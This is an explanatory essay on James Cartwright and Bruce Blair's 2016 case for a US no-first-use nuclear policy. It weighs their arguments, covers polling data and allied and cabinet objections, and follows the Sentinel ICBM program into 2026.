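# Bruce Blair and James Cartwright's 2016 case for no first use of nuclear weapons

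## What no-first-use means and what Obama was considering in 2016

On August 14, 2016, the New York Times published an op-ed by James Cartwright and Bruce Blair urging President Barack Obama to declare that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first. Cartwright, a retired general, had commanded US nuclear forces under President George W. Bush. Blair, a former missile launch officer, was a research scholar at Princeton University. The United States had kept the option of using them first since the early Cold War, and Obama, with five months left in office, was already considering whether to give it up.

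In *End the First-Use Policy for Nuclear Weapons*, Cartwright and Blair (2016) asked Obama to make no-first-use "a core principle of United States security policy", which they said a commander in chief could do overnight, and to promote the same rule among all nine countries that have nuclear weapons. They also proposed that he begin retiring the country's land-based missiles before leaving office. Obama would order the Defense Department to move 550 weapons from active deployment into long-term storage, leaving about 1,000 strategic (long-range) warheads deployed. They argued that first use had become unnecessary and a threat to national survival.

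### The vocabulary

A government's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. A no-first-use policy commits it to using them only after a nuclear attack on itself or its allies. The inclusion of allies matters because the United States has promised to protect countries such as Japan, South Korea and the NATO members, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This promise is called extended deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella. Under no-first-use, a president could still respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear attack on Tokyo, but not to an attack with tanks, conventional bombs or nerve gas.

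"Sole purpose" is a different declaration from no-first-use, though the two are often mentioned together. A government that adopts it declares that its nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, respond to one. If enemy tanks invaded an ally and the ally's army were losing, a president who responded with nuclear weapons would break a no-first-use promise. Under sole purpose, the president could order the same strike without breaking an explicit commitment about conduct, even though it would be contrary to the weapons' declared purpose.

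How much room that leaves depends on the wording. Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang, in War on the Rocks' *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use*, recommended a sole-purpose declaration as an alternative to no-first-use, which they thought might lack credibility without large changes to US forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Is the Sole Purpose of U.S. Nuclear Weapons?* makes the related point that President Joe Biden's language on sole purpose did not by itself settle the question of no-first-use. Both pieces came years after the 2016 debate, in which people distinguished less carefully between the two declarations. Kingston Reif and Daryl Kimball (2016) of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, supported the option then before Obama's cabinet and described it as a single policy containing both.

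First use is also different from a first strike. First use is any nuclear attack by the side that uses nuclear weapons first, even a single small bomb dropped on those tanks. A first strike is a first use meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can fire them, such as a salvo aimed at the silos that house its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The usual protection against a first strike is a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive a nuclear attack and be used to retaliate, above all those on submarines at sea.

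The silo example also shows where sole purpose is least restrictive. If the missiles in those silos seemed about to launch, an official could defend destroying them as a way of stopping a nuclear attack, which is arguably what the weapons are for. No-first-use forbids the same strike. Cartwright and Blair did not always keep to this vocabulary. They wrote of US plans for "first strikes" to repel a Soviet invasion of Europe, but firing nuclear weapons at an invading army is first use even if it hits no Soviet missiles.

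Launch on warning is the practice of firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. This is retaliation if the sensors are right, but on a false alarm the country would start a nuclear war by mistake, whatever its stated policy on first use. In a June 2016 Politico article, quoted in Ploughshares Fund's *Change Coming to U.S. Nuclear Strategy*, Blair defined no-first-use as giving up "the option of ever initiating the use of U.S. nuclear weapons" and listed "no-launch-on-warning" as a separate change Obama was contemplating.

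### US policy up to 2016

The United States adopted the first-use option in response to the Soviet army. Holdren (2020), in *The overwhelming case for no first use*, dates it to the Berlin crisis of 1948, when the United States had demobilized after the Second World War and the Soviet Union had not. (John Holdren was Obama's science adviser and favors the no-first-use pledge.) To make the threat of first use believable, the United States built nuclear artillery shells, nuclear landmines and short-range rockets for the battlefield. Kimball (2016), in *Taking First-Use of Nukes Off the Table*, adds that American leaders feared large-scale use of chemical and biological weapons.

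NATO adopted the policy of keeping first use as an option and maintained it after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. As Holdren recounts, President Bill Clinton's first defense secretary, Les Aspin, ordered a review in 1993 and suggested that no-first-use could become the basis of a new policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. The review came out in 1994, after Aspin had left office, and rejected the idea. In 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet Union's no-first-use pledge, citing a shift in the balance of conventional forces in Europe toward NATO. First use has appealed most to whichever side expected to lose a conventional war, which makes the option awkward for the United States because it was no longer in that position by the 1990s.

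Washington preferred calculated ambiguity, which meant deliberately leaving open whether a non-nuclear attack could bring a nuclear response. In 2009 a bipartisan commission that Congress had set up to study the country's strategic posture advised keeping this approach. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official arguing against a no-first-use pledge, quotes the commission's advice in *Once Again* (2016) that Washington "should not abandon calculated ambiguity" and stresses that the conclusion was unanimous. The commission conceded that the United States no longer needed nuclear weapons to deter a major conventional attack, so long as its conventional forces stayed strong, but it would not take that for granted over the long term. William Perry, a former defense secretary who chaired the commission, had come out in favor of no-first-use by August 2016.

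The Obama administration set out its policy in the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of what US nuclear weapons are for and how many the country needs. The review said the weapons' "fundamental role" was to "deter nuclear attack on the United States, our allies, and partners". This was narrower than the role in the Bush administration's review, which had reportedly described the weapons as a deterrent to a wide range of threats, including large conventional forces. But as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus* points out, a fundamental role leaves room for other roles, and some experts had wanted the word "sole". The administration made that a goal instead, saying it would strengthen conventional forces with the objective of making deterrence of nuclear attack "the sole purpose of U.S. nuclear weapons".

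The administration also promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none and were complying with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most of the world has renounced them. That took most countries off the list of possible targets. Russia and China remained on it, as did North Korea. Reif and Kimball list three situations in which Washington still kept the option of going first:

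- to head off a nuclear attack, whether real or only suspected
- to deal with an enemy that might use chemical or biological weapons
- to halt a massive conventional threat to US forces or allies

A no-first-use pledge would have closed all three.

Two nuclear-armed countries had already made such pledges, and Cartwright and Blair cited both. China, the one they named as a model for Obama to follow, made its pledge in 1964, when it tested its first bomb. India adopted the policy after its 1998 tests, but Firstpost notes that its pledge has an exception for chemical and biological attacks, which some scholars think weakens it significantly. India's policy therefore falls somewhat short of no-first-use as defined here.

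### The two authors

Cartwright led US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, from 2004 to 2007 and was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2007 to 2011, according to the European Leadership Network's *James E. Cartwright*. He was therefore the second-ranking officer in the US military when the Obama administration declined to adopt no-first-use in 2010.

After retiring, Cartwright chaired a commission for Global Zero, an organization that seeks to eliminate nuclear weapons. The commission's members included Chuck Hagel, a former Republican senator whom Obama later made defense secretary. In 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *Former STRATCOM Head Calls for Cuts*, the commission proposed cutting the U.S. arsenal by 80 percent, to 900 warheads, and deploying only half of them. The deployed warheads would take 24 to 72 hours to prepare for launch,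 while missiles on alert took minutes. The United States would also eliminate all its ICBMs and tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones intended for battlefields.

The commission sized this force partly to make an American first strike impossible. Russian sources had told its members that a "decapitating" strike, one that knocks out a country's ability to respond at the very start, would take 300 US warheads on alert. Under the proposal, the six submarines on patrol would carry 270. Cartwright had thus argued for scrapping the ICBMs four years before the op-ed, but for different reasons, including that US missiles would have to fly over Russia to reach any other target.

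Blair had served much further down the chain of command. The Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Bruce G. Blair, Acclaimed Expert on the Risks of Nuclear War, Dies* (2020) records that he was in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and spent part of that time working 24-hour shifts in a bunker near Malmstrom Air Force Base, where he was responsible for ten Minuteman II missiles and served as backup for forty more. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the Nixon administration put Blair's missiles on higher alert as a signal to Moscow.

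Blair went on to study how governments control nuclear weapons and how that control could fail. In the 1980s he directed a study of US nuclear command systems for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Defense Department judged the draft too sensitive even for Congress, then seized and shredded every copy. Blair later co-founded Global Zero and joined Princeton's research staff in 2013. In a 2018 report, he called for replacing what he termed a warfighting posture, a label US officials reject, with a deterrence-only posture. The first means forces and plans aimed at destroying the enemy's nuclear forces, and the second means a smaller force built only to survive an attack and retaliate.

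Between them, Blair and Cartwright had worked at both the top and the bottom of the nuclear command system, which few critics of nuclear policy could claim. They were also committed advocates who had worked together for several years in an organization that aimed to abolish nuclear weapons.

### How the question reopened

Obama had promised in Prague in April 2009 to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in US strategy. On June 6, 2016, ten days after Obama visited Hiroshima, deputy national security adviser Ben Rhodes reviewed the record on that promise before an audience of arms control specialists. The transcript, in the Arms Control Association's *June 6 Annual Meeting* (2016), shows Rhodes being fairly frank about what had gone wrong. President Vladimir Putin would not negotiate further cuts. The Senate would not ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests. The administration had concluded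 that it could safely reduce its deployed strategic warheads by another third, but it wanted Russia to make cuts too, and so nothing had happened. (That third is nearly the same reduction that Cartwright and Blair proposed in August, since the New START treaty with Russia capped each side at 1,550. They were willing to do it alone.)

Rhodes then told the audience that "this is not a closed account" and that over the next seven months the administration would consider "additional steps that can be taken to reduce the role of nuclear weapons", along with ways to lower the risk of inadvertent use. He never mentioned no-first-use. The Arms Control Association's *Obama Weighs Nuclear Options* (2016) reported that Rhodes listed categories of options and gave no timetable for a decision.

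Blair's Politico article followed on June 22 and identified one of those steps as no-first-use. Payne wrote on July 5 that the administration was "reportedly" considering no-first-use, citing Blair in a footnote.

Firmer reporting came on July 10 from the Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin. Rogin (2016), in *Obama plans major nuclear policy changes in his final months*, cited several US officials who had received briefings on the options and said that a no-first-use declaration was among them. The national security cabinet had already met twice to go through the list. It also included:

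- a UN Security Council resolution affirming a ban on nuclear tests
- an offer to Russia to extend New START's limits by five years
- cancelling or delaying a new nuclear cruise missile
- taking most deployed weapons off high alert
- scaling back a modernization program that would cost about $350 billion over ten years

By design, none of these steps needed formal approval from Congress, which was much of their appeal after the failures Rhodes had described. A no-first-use declaration was simpler than most of the other steps because it didn't require Russia's agreement or a United Nations vote. But Rogin warned that policies made in a hurry and without Congress might not long outlast Obama's presidency. Cartwright and Blair seem to have recognized this problem, since they added that the next president "ought to stay that course".

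By July 12 the Japan Times (2016) had relayed Rogin's report to readers in Japan, which is under the US nuclear umbrella. Obama had not yet decided whether to adopt no first use when the op-ed appeared a month later.

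## The op-ed's argument, premise by premise

Cartwright and Blair were writing for a newspaper and gave little support for most of their claims. Some of the claims are about promising not to use nuclear weapons first, and others are about scrapping particular missiles, which a president could do without promising anything. Cartwright and Blair did not separate the two, so it is worth asking whether the promise or the scrapping would produce each benefit.

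### Conventional strength

Cartwright and Blair started from the premise that nuclear weapons "no longer serve any purpose beyond deterring the first use" of such weapons by others. American commanders, they wrote, had once planned to use them for other purposes, including defeating China and North Korea and destroying chemical and biological weapons. They argued that conventional and cyber weapons, alliances and economic power had since replaced nuclear weapons in those roles.

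Payne had attacked this idea in July. A government that wants to attack an American ally with tanks or nerve gas must currently allow for some chance of a nuclear response. A pledge would remove that chance and give the aggressor what Payne called "a free pass". American conventional superiority doesn't fully answer him, because he worried about leaders who misjudge the odds. Such leaders need only a path "that allows them some vision of success", and fear of nuclear retaliation helps to close off such paths. He thought 2016 was an especially bad time for such a pledge, since Russia had been changing borders by force and had reportedly rehearsed an invasion of Norway, Finland, Sweden and Denmark with 33,000 troops.

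Payne's historical argument is weaker than his logical one. He wrote that there was "no doubt whatsoever" that the nuclear threat had deterred war, and noted that the share of the world's population that dies in wars has fallen since 1945. The Trump administration later used the same argument in its Nuclear Posture Review. Blair, Sleight and Foley (2018), in *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, replied that this argument is nearly impossible to prove or disprove, because so many other things could explain the absence of a great-power war.

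A better reply is that few people would believe the threat. Holdren quotes the arms control specialists Steve Fetter and Jon Wolfsthal, who found "few if any scenarios" in which a threat to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons would be credible. A president with effective conventional options would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war instead. Holdren adds that adversaries tend to assume the worst, so they would fear a nuclear response almost as much after a pledge as before it, because the United States would still have the weapons. He admits that American forces will not be immediately superior everywhere they might have to fight, and proposes getting better at moving troops and supplies quickly.

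Biological weapons are the hardest case for the op-ed. Cartwright and Blair called first use against countries or terrorists with chemical or biological weapons "gratuitous", since other means of countering them existed. The 2009 commission that Payne cites had opposed a pledge partly because it would weaken deterrence of biological attack. Two years after the op-ed, Blair and his co-authors conceded that a case for going first could possibly exist if all of the following were true:

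- a state was carrying out repeated attacks with a fast-acting biological agent
- it kept the agent in a place that only a nuclear weapon could destroy
- the United States had very reliable intelligence on both points

Such places exist, since by Blair's own analysis conventional weapons can destroy almost any target except the most heavily hardened ones, such as missile silos and some command posts. But Blair and colleagues thought the whole combination very unlikely and did not want to write an exception for it. They expected a pledge with no exceptions to strengthen the Non-Proliferation Treaty by assuring every non-nuclear country that the United States would never attack it with nuclear weapons. It is reasonable to judge that these benefits outweigh the risks, but that is a weaker claim than "gratuitous".

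The concession also covers only the destruction of a stockpile, while Payne and the commission wanted to deter the attack itself. To deter it, Blair and colleagues would threaten to destroy the regime by conventional means and prosecute those responsible. Holdren doubts that a state would try a biological attack unless it expected to hide its role, in which case a nuclear threat would do little to deter it.

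### The consequences of going first

Cartwright and Blair argued that using nuclear weapons first against Russia or China would endanger American survival by "encouraging full-scale retaliation". Blair later estimated that even an all-out American surprise attack would leave Russia with about 100 warheads on mobile missiles hidden in the field, one for each of the 100 largest US cities, where about 62 million people live. He estimated that at least a dozen US cities would remain exposed in a war with China.

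Dropping a single small bomb on an invading army is a different matter, and nobody knows whether Russia would respond with an all-out nuclear attack. Blair argues that it would because American nuclear exercises, in his experience, always escalated to an all-out exchange, but this is evidence only of what American planners expect. Payne could accept Blair's claim anyway, because he wanted the enemy to worry that the United States might use nuclear weapons, and a threat can be useful even if carrying it out would be a disaster. The danger of escalation counts against him mainly because it makes the threat harder to believe, and because a president might one day feel obliged to carry it out.

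On North Korea, Cartwright and Blair warned that first use would probably blanket Japan, and possibly South Korea, with deadly fallout. Holdren likewise suggests that Japan's leaders consider which way the fallout would drift. None of them gives a calculation. A nuclear weapon produces a great deal of local fallout if it explodes at ground level, but little if it explodes high in the air. The warning is plausible because the obvious targets in North Korea are underground, which would favor ground-level explosions. It applies just as much to nuclear retaliation against North Korea, which a no-first-use pledge would still allow.

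### Calmer crises

The op-ed's claim about crises is that other leaders "would be calmed by the knowledge" that Americans regarded their nuclear weapons as deterrents. A leader who expects a nuclear attack has a reason to fire first, while there are still missiles to fire, and the other side knows this and has the same reason. If the leader stops expecting an American attack, the pressure drops on both sides. Blair and colleagues give the example of 1983, when, by their account, fear of a surprise attack led the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov to seriously consider striking first. (The Soviet Union had publicly renounced first use the year before, so a pledge evidently does not stop a frightened government from considering it.)

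A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would still leave adversaries afraid of American conventional weapons. Blair and colleagues wrote that these weapons increasingly put other countries' nuclear forces at risk, and that this had pushed those countries toward using nuclear weapons early. The conventional strength that makes nuclear first use unnecessary for the United States therefore adds to its adversaries' fear.

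This benefit is also in some tension with Holdren's reply to Payne. If adversaries assume the worst whatever Washington promises, a promise won't calm them much. Conversely, Payne's free pass exists only if aggressors believe the pledge, and an aggressor who believed it would also have less reason to strike first in a crisis. Blair and colleagues dealt with this partly by asking for changes to the forces themselves, which other governments could observe.

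### The silo missiles

The biggest such change the op-ed proposed was eliminating the ICBMs, which Cartwright and Blair described as "mainly for first-use". Russia knows where every silo is, and if it attacked, the United States would have about half an hour to launch the missiles before losing them. They are therefore suited to striking first or launching on warning, but poorly suited to retaliating after an attack. The op-ed also proposed eliminating the tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, which would lose much of their purpose under a no-first-use pledge.

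One argument for the silos does not depend on first use. An enemy hoping to disarm the United States would have to use warheads on all of them. The Los Alamos Study Group, an anti-nuclear organization in New Mexico, raised the possibility that drawing those warheads might be the silos' only real use in its August 2016 commentary *Two recent articles regarding a possible Obama “no first use” policy*, though it still wanted the replacement missile cancelled. The other common argument is that the silos are insurance in case a future technology makes submarines easier to find. Cartwright and Blair called the submarines "extremely survivable" and did not discuss either argument.

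Blair and Cartwright's numbers are not quite consistent. They wrote as if the 550 weapons going into storage were all land-based missiles, but the Los Alamos Study Group pointed out that the United States had only 431 ICBMs deployed that March. *Americans on Nuclear Weapons* (Kull, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019) calculated that scrapping a slightly later force of about 400 would cut the total from 1,550 warheads to 1,150. Obama would have had to remove about 150 more from submarines or bombers to reach 1,000. The 550 looks like the treaty limit of 1,550 minus 1,000.

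Cartwright and Blair estimated that relying on submarines and bombers would save about $100 billion over three decades. Kull and colleagues used a range of $120 billion to $140 billion. The higher figure was for a plan that did not move the lost warheads onto other systems.

The United States has instead gone ahead with a new ICBM, Sentinel, to replace its Minuteman III missiles. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that critical cost and schedule overruns forced a Pentagon review in early 2024. Officials blamed the construction work more than the missile, because the Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos but found many of them too old or too expensive to upgrade. The Pentagon let the program continue, and in 2025 the Air Force decided to dig 450 new silos, up to 120 of which may be on land it would have to buy.

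Sentinel also lost its formal approval for full development because of the review. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reported that a new decision was due by the end of 2026, and *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported on December 5 that the decision was close. The first flight test is planned for 2027, according to *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026).

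Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* noted that the Air Force did not have new cost figures ready in September 2026, so nobody can properly update the op-ed's $100 billion figure. That figure is probably too low as a measure of the cost of keeping land-based missiles, given the overruns and the decision to dig new silos. Cancelling Sentinel now would not recover what the Air Force has already spent.

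### Accidents and launch on warning

Cartwright and Blair wrote that no-first-use would reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorized launch. They reasoned that a country without vulnerable missiles in silos has no need to launch on warning. The benefit therefore comes from scrapping the missiles, and a president could have had all of it by scrapping them without making any declaration. If Obama had made the declaration but left the ICBMs in their silos, a president would still have had only half an hour to judge whether the sensors were right, and the pledge would not have prevented a launch on a false alarm.

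Even scrapping them might not be enough to end the need to launch on warning. Blair and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the networks linking the president to the nuclear forces are so vulnerable that fear of losing them "all but compels" leaders to order a launch during a crisis, however many weapons could survive an attack. Submarines can wait for months, but only if someone can still send them an order. The government would also have to strengthen those networks.

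The op-ed also relied on bombers, which "can be sent aloft on warning", stay up until the situation becomes clear and, unlike missiles, be called back. But Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the United States keeps its nuclear bombers off alert in peacetime. In a crisis, crews would load the weapons and stand ready to take off at ten minutes' notice. In a surprise attack on an ordinary day, crews would not have time to do this, and the bombers would be about as vulnerable on their runways as the missiles in their silos. A president would have to put the bombers on alert before they could provide the flexibility that Cartwright and Blair described, and an adversary might take that as preparation for an attack. Blair's 2018 plan kept bombers in reserve and relied mainly on submarines.

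### Control over the president

The claim about civilian control depends mostly on spending. Cartwright and Blair wanted to put some of the savings into command centers and communications, so that a president would be less likely to lose control of nuclear operations early in a war. A government could pay for this without pledging no first use, and Blair's own account of the networks suggests that it should.

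Blair and Cartwright also wrote that no first use would limit a president's ability to start a nuclear war by "imposing procedural and physical constraints", but they did not say what the constraints would be. The Los Alamos Study Group asked who would impose them on a commander in chief, and whether it might be some secret authority above the president.

Blair's later work describes less alarming physical constraints. The United States could keep too few warheads ready to launch for a sudden decapitating strike on Russia, which Blair and colleagues thought would take about 270. It could also set up its submarines to need 24 to 72 hours of preparation before firing. That would delay retaliation as much as first use, so the rest of the force would have to survive the wait.

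A law could impose a procedural constraint. Kull and colleagues describe a bill before Congress in 2019 that would have required a president to obtain a declaration of war before using nuclear weapons first.

Obama could have declared no first use overnight, but the other steps would have taken longer. Blair and colleagues allowed ten years for phasing out the ICBMs, and a new law would have had to go through Congress, which the administration was trying to avoid. A declaration on its own would have constrained Obama only as long as he chose to keep it, and his successor could have withdrawn it just as quickly as he made it.

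### What Americans think

Cartwright and Blair wrote that the American people "overwhelmingly support" a no-first-use policy, and cited a recent survey in which two-thirds said the United States should use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack or not at all. The wording closely follows HuffPost's report on a poll that it ran with YouGov on August 4–7, 2016. The pollsters interviewed 1,000 adults from an opt-in online panel, days after a television host said that Donald Trump had repeatedly asked an adviser why the United States couldn't use its nuclear weapons. (Trump's campaign denied it.)

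In YouGov's *Poll Results* (2016), the two-thirds combines the half of respondents who would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack with the 17 percent who would never use them. Another 18 percent would use them first in certain circumstances, and 16 percent were not sure. The 17 percent reject even the retaliation that Cartwright and Blair's policy depends on, so support for the policy itself was closer to half. The question was also about when to use the weapons, not whether the government should make a public promise.

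Public opinion on that question has since moved toward restraint. In a YouGov poll from the fall of 2025, 56 percent of respondents would use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, and 21 percent would never use them. Support for first use had fallen to 7 percent.

In early 2019, Kull and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of registered voters and found much more support for physical and procedural constraints on nuclear weapons than for a no-first-use pledge. Respondents first received a briefing and arguments for and against each option, which experts on different sides had reviewed. Only 22 percent then wanted the United States to declare that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Another 18 percent wanted it to announce the conditions for first use, and 57 percent, including 51 percent of Democrats, wanted it to stay ambiguous. But 61 percent supported phasing out ICBMs,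 and 68 percent wanted Congress to pass the law requiring a declaration of war before first use.

People also answer differently when the question describes a specific war. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, reported a July 2015 experiment that recreated the choice the United States faced in 1945. A representative sample of Americans read a made-up news story in which Iran attacked a US warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran, at a cost of about 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the strike would have been first use.

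When the story said the nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 56 percent preferred it to continuing the invasion, according to the researchers' later summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power*. In a separate group, which read that conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67 percent preferred the attack, so some people were put off because the weapon was nuclear. Sagan said in a talk on the experiment that 60 percent would approve of the nuclear strike if the president ordered it, and the figure was the same when the death toll rose to two million.

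The survey's story offered only two ways to end the war, which may have raised support for the bomb. The researchers called their test conservative because a survey cannot reproduce the urgency of a real war. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that they concluded public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president" considering nuclear use in wartime.

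## Why allies and cabinet officials objected, and what Obama decided

Obama met stronger resistance from his cabinet and allied governments than from the public. Sonne, Lubold and Lee reported in the Wall Street Journal on August 12, 2016, two days before the op-ed appeared, that a no-first-use declaration had drawn opposition at a National Security Council meeting in July. Secretary of State John Kerry, Defense Secretary Ash Carter and Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, whose department maintains the country's warheads, opposed it. Obama did not decide at the meeting. Nearly all published accounts of the meeting rely on anonymous sources.

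### Inside the administration

Kerry cited the concerns of allies that depend on US nuclear forces. Carter worried that a no-first-use pledge could make those allies doubt American protection and lead some to start their own nuclear weapons programs. If he was right, a policy meant partly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would have encouraged it. Moniz was also opposed, according to a single source, but Sonne and colleagues did not report why.

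In a September New York Times report, excerpted in Hot Air's *Obama unlikely to vow no first use of nuclear weapons* (2016), senior aides at the Defense and State departments gave another reason. They said Carter and Kerry thought it was the wrong time for a declaration because Russia and China were making new moves from the Baltic to the South China Sea. Advisers also warned that a pledge would rattle Japan and South Korea. Comments by Donald Trump, then the Republican presidential nominee, had already made both countries worry that the United States would pull back from Asia. William Perry, the former defense secretary, disagreed about the timing and said a pledge would only formalize what had been unspoken American policy for decades.

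The objection about timing is narrower than Carter's because it would no longer apply once tensions eased. Carter's concern was that allies could lose faith in American protection, which could happen even in a calm year.

Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James objected on the record. AFP's *US Air Force head 'concerned' about no-first-use nuke idea* (2016) quotes her telling a Washington think tank on August 4 that some ambiguity was "not necessarily a bad thing" and that "you don't necessarily want to show all your cards all the time". This was the old argument for calculated ambiguity. James was also responsible for the land-based missiles that Cartwright and Blair wanted to scrap.

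The unnamed sources are fairly convincing on the main point, that Kerry and Carter opposed the pledge, because both newspapers reported it. They are less reliable on how likely the pledge was to fail, because officials who disliked it had an interest in making it look doomed.

### What the allies told Washington

In an August column that Jewish World Review reprinted, Josh Rogin reported that Japan, South Korea, France and Britain had privately raised concerns with the administration. Sonne and colleagues named the same four countries, and one of their sources added Germany. The most useful named source is Joe Cirincione, president of the Ploughshares Fund, who wanted a no-first-use pledge and so had little reason to exaggerate the opposition. He understood that allied defense ministries had lobbied the White House, and called those allies "nervous nellies".

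Allied diplomats shared Payne's worry that a pledge would make a conventional attack more tempting, and they doubted that other countries would copy an American pledge. The European allies also worried that different policies on first use could make it hard for the United States, Britain and France to coordinate in an emergency. All three have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Many allied officials were also upset that their governments had first learned of the review from the Washington Post. Consultation could have dealt with that last complaint, but probably not with the others.

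Rogin cited two government officials who said that Japanese Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had personally told Admiral Harry Harris, the head of US Pacific Command, that a no-first-use pledge would weaken deterrence of countries like North Korea and make conflict more likely. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the conversation had probably taken place on July 26, when Abe and Harris met in Tokyo. Abe denied the report later in August, according to Schneidmiller's *No Confirmation of “No First Use,” But Plenty of Talk* (2016).

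The meeting certainly happened. Two anonymous officials said Abe raised no-first-use there, but he denied it and had a political reason to do so. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Japan Is Not an Obstacle to a US “No-First-Use” Policy* (2021) cites a survey in which three-quarters of Japanese people wanted their country to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The evidence that Abe's government opposed the pledge is much better. By July 15, government sources had told reporters that Tokyo wanted talks with Washington to convey its "strong concern", according to The Japan Times' *Japan Seeks Talks with U.S. over ‘No First Use’ Nuclear Policy Change* (2016). Earlier Japanese governments had taken the same position. Romei (2019), in *Japan and the Nuclear Challenge in a New Era of Rising Tensions*, recounts that in 1994 an American negotiator proposed dropping the threat of first use against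 North Korea once it complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shunji Yanai, a senior Japanese official, objected that this would "punch a hole in the American nuclear umbrella". In 2003 another Japanese diplomat asked Washington not to make North Korea any such promise.

The exception came in 2009, after the Democratic Party of Japan won power from Abe's party. Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada wrote to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, and Romei says his letter suggested talks on an American no-first-use policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Japanese Government Rejects TLAM/N Claim* says Okada expressed interest in restricting nuclear weapons to deterring nuclear use, which is closer to sole purpose. Abe's party returned to power in 2012 and again opposed a pledge.

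Many prominent Japanese disagreed with their government in 2016. RECNA's *Dispatches from Nagasaki No.17* records that the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki wrote to the government on August 10 asking it to support the pledge. Organizations of atomic bomb survivors asked Abe not to obstruct the pledge, and a former foreign minister, Yoriko Kawaguchi, signed a statement in favor.

### Would allies have built their own weapons?

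Brookings' *Before moving to “no first use,” think about Northeast Asia*, published that summer, explains Carter's fear. Allies without nuclear weapons had long relied on an American commitment to use them if an enemy attacked with conventional forces, which was partly why they had been willing to go without their own. Any sign of wavering by Washington would set off "worst-case fears". Brad Roberts, who had worked on nuclear policy in Obama's Pentagon, called keeping the first-use option a necessary "non-proliferation measure" because Japan opposed giving it up.

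The argument holds only if a no-first-use pledge removes protection that allies value, they lose confidence in the United States as a result, and at least one of them decides to build a nuclear weapon.

A pledge would remove some protection, but perhaps not much, since the threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack would remain. An essay, *Why Japan Should Support No First Use* (2017), considers three wars in which Japan might want the United States to go first:

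- **A clash with China over the Senkaku Islands.** These are uninhabited, and using nuclear weapons to defend them would turn world opinion against both allies.
- **A non-nuclear attack by North Korea.** The United States would have to be sure of destroying all of North Korea's nuclear weapons, or the survivors might hit Tokyo.
- **A war over Taiwan in which China fires conventional missiles at US bases in Japan.** Some Chinese bases hold both nuclear and conventional missiles, so China could mistake a nuclear attack on one of them for the start of a first strike, and retaliate against Japan.

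Japan probably would not want an American nuclear attack in any of these cases. Japanese officials might still value the threat of one, but the Union of Concerned Scientists found that those who favored keeping the option had not identified any scenario in which it would be needed.

*U.S. Adoption of No-First-Use and its Effects on Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2016 paper from Blair's organization, Global Zero, dealt mainly with allied confidence. Its main evidence on South Korea was a 2012 poll in which fewer than half of respondents believed the United States would use nuclear weapons even if North Korea had used them first. People who doubt that Washington would retaliate are unlikely to count on it to use nuclear weapons first. Global Zero concluded that a no-first-use pledge would not take away any protection South Koreans believed they had, and that they needed firmer promises of retaliation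 and conventional help.

This is a reasonable inference, but the poll didn't test it. South Koreans who already doubted American promises might have taken a no-first-use pledge as one more sign that Washington wanted to stay out of a nuclear war.

Global Zero acknowledged that most Japanese security officials and experts preferred the existing ambiguity, but cited interviews from 2010 suggesting that they would tolerate a no-first-use pledge. It took these from Gregory Kulacki's *Japan Can Accept No First Use* (2016). Kulacki worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned for the pledge, and the interviews took place during the brief period when Abe's party was out of power. They are therefore weak evidence of how Abe's government would have reacted six years later.

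The last step, an ally's decision to build a bomb, was most plausible in South Korea. Global Zero's paper cited three 2016 polls in which 52, 54 and 68 percent of respondents supported South Korean nuclear weapons. Global Zero described support as generally rising over the previous decade, but it fell from 64 percent in 2013 to 54 percent in 2016 in Gallup Korea's poll, the only one the paper listed for two different years. The pollsters did not ask whether an American no-first-use pledge would change respondents' minds. South Korea's leaders consistently rejected building a bomb, which Global Zero attributed to their fear of damaging the alliance with the United States.

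In Japan, 72 percent of respondents to a 2009 newspaper poll wanted to keep the country's Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which forbid making, possessing or admitting nuclear weapons. Japan stores enough plutonium, under international inspection, for about 1,300 warheads, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. But in 1970 and 1995 the government secretly studied whether to build nuclear weapons, and decided against it both times. The 1995 study cast doubt on whether they would be worth having even if the Non-Proliferation Treaty collapsed and the alliance with the United States broke down.

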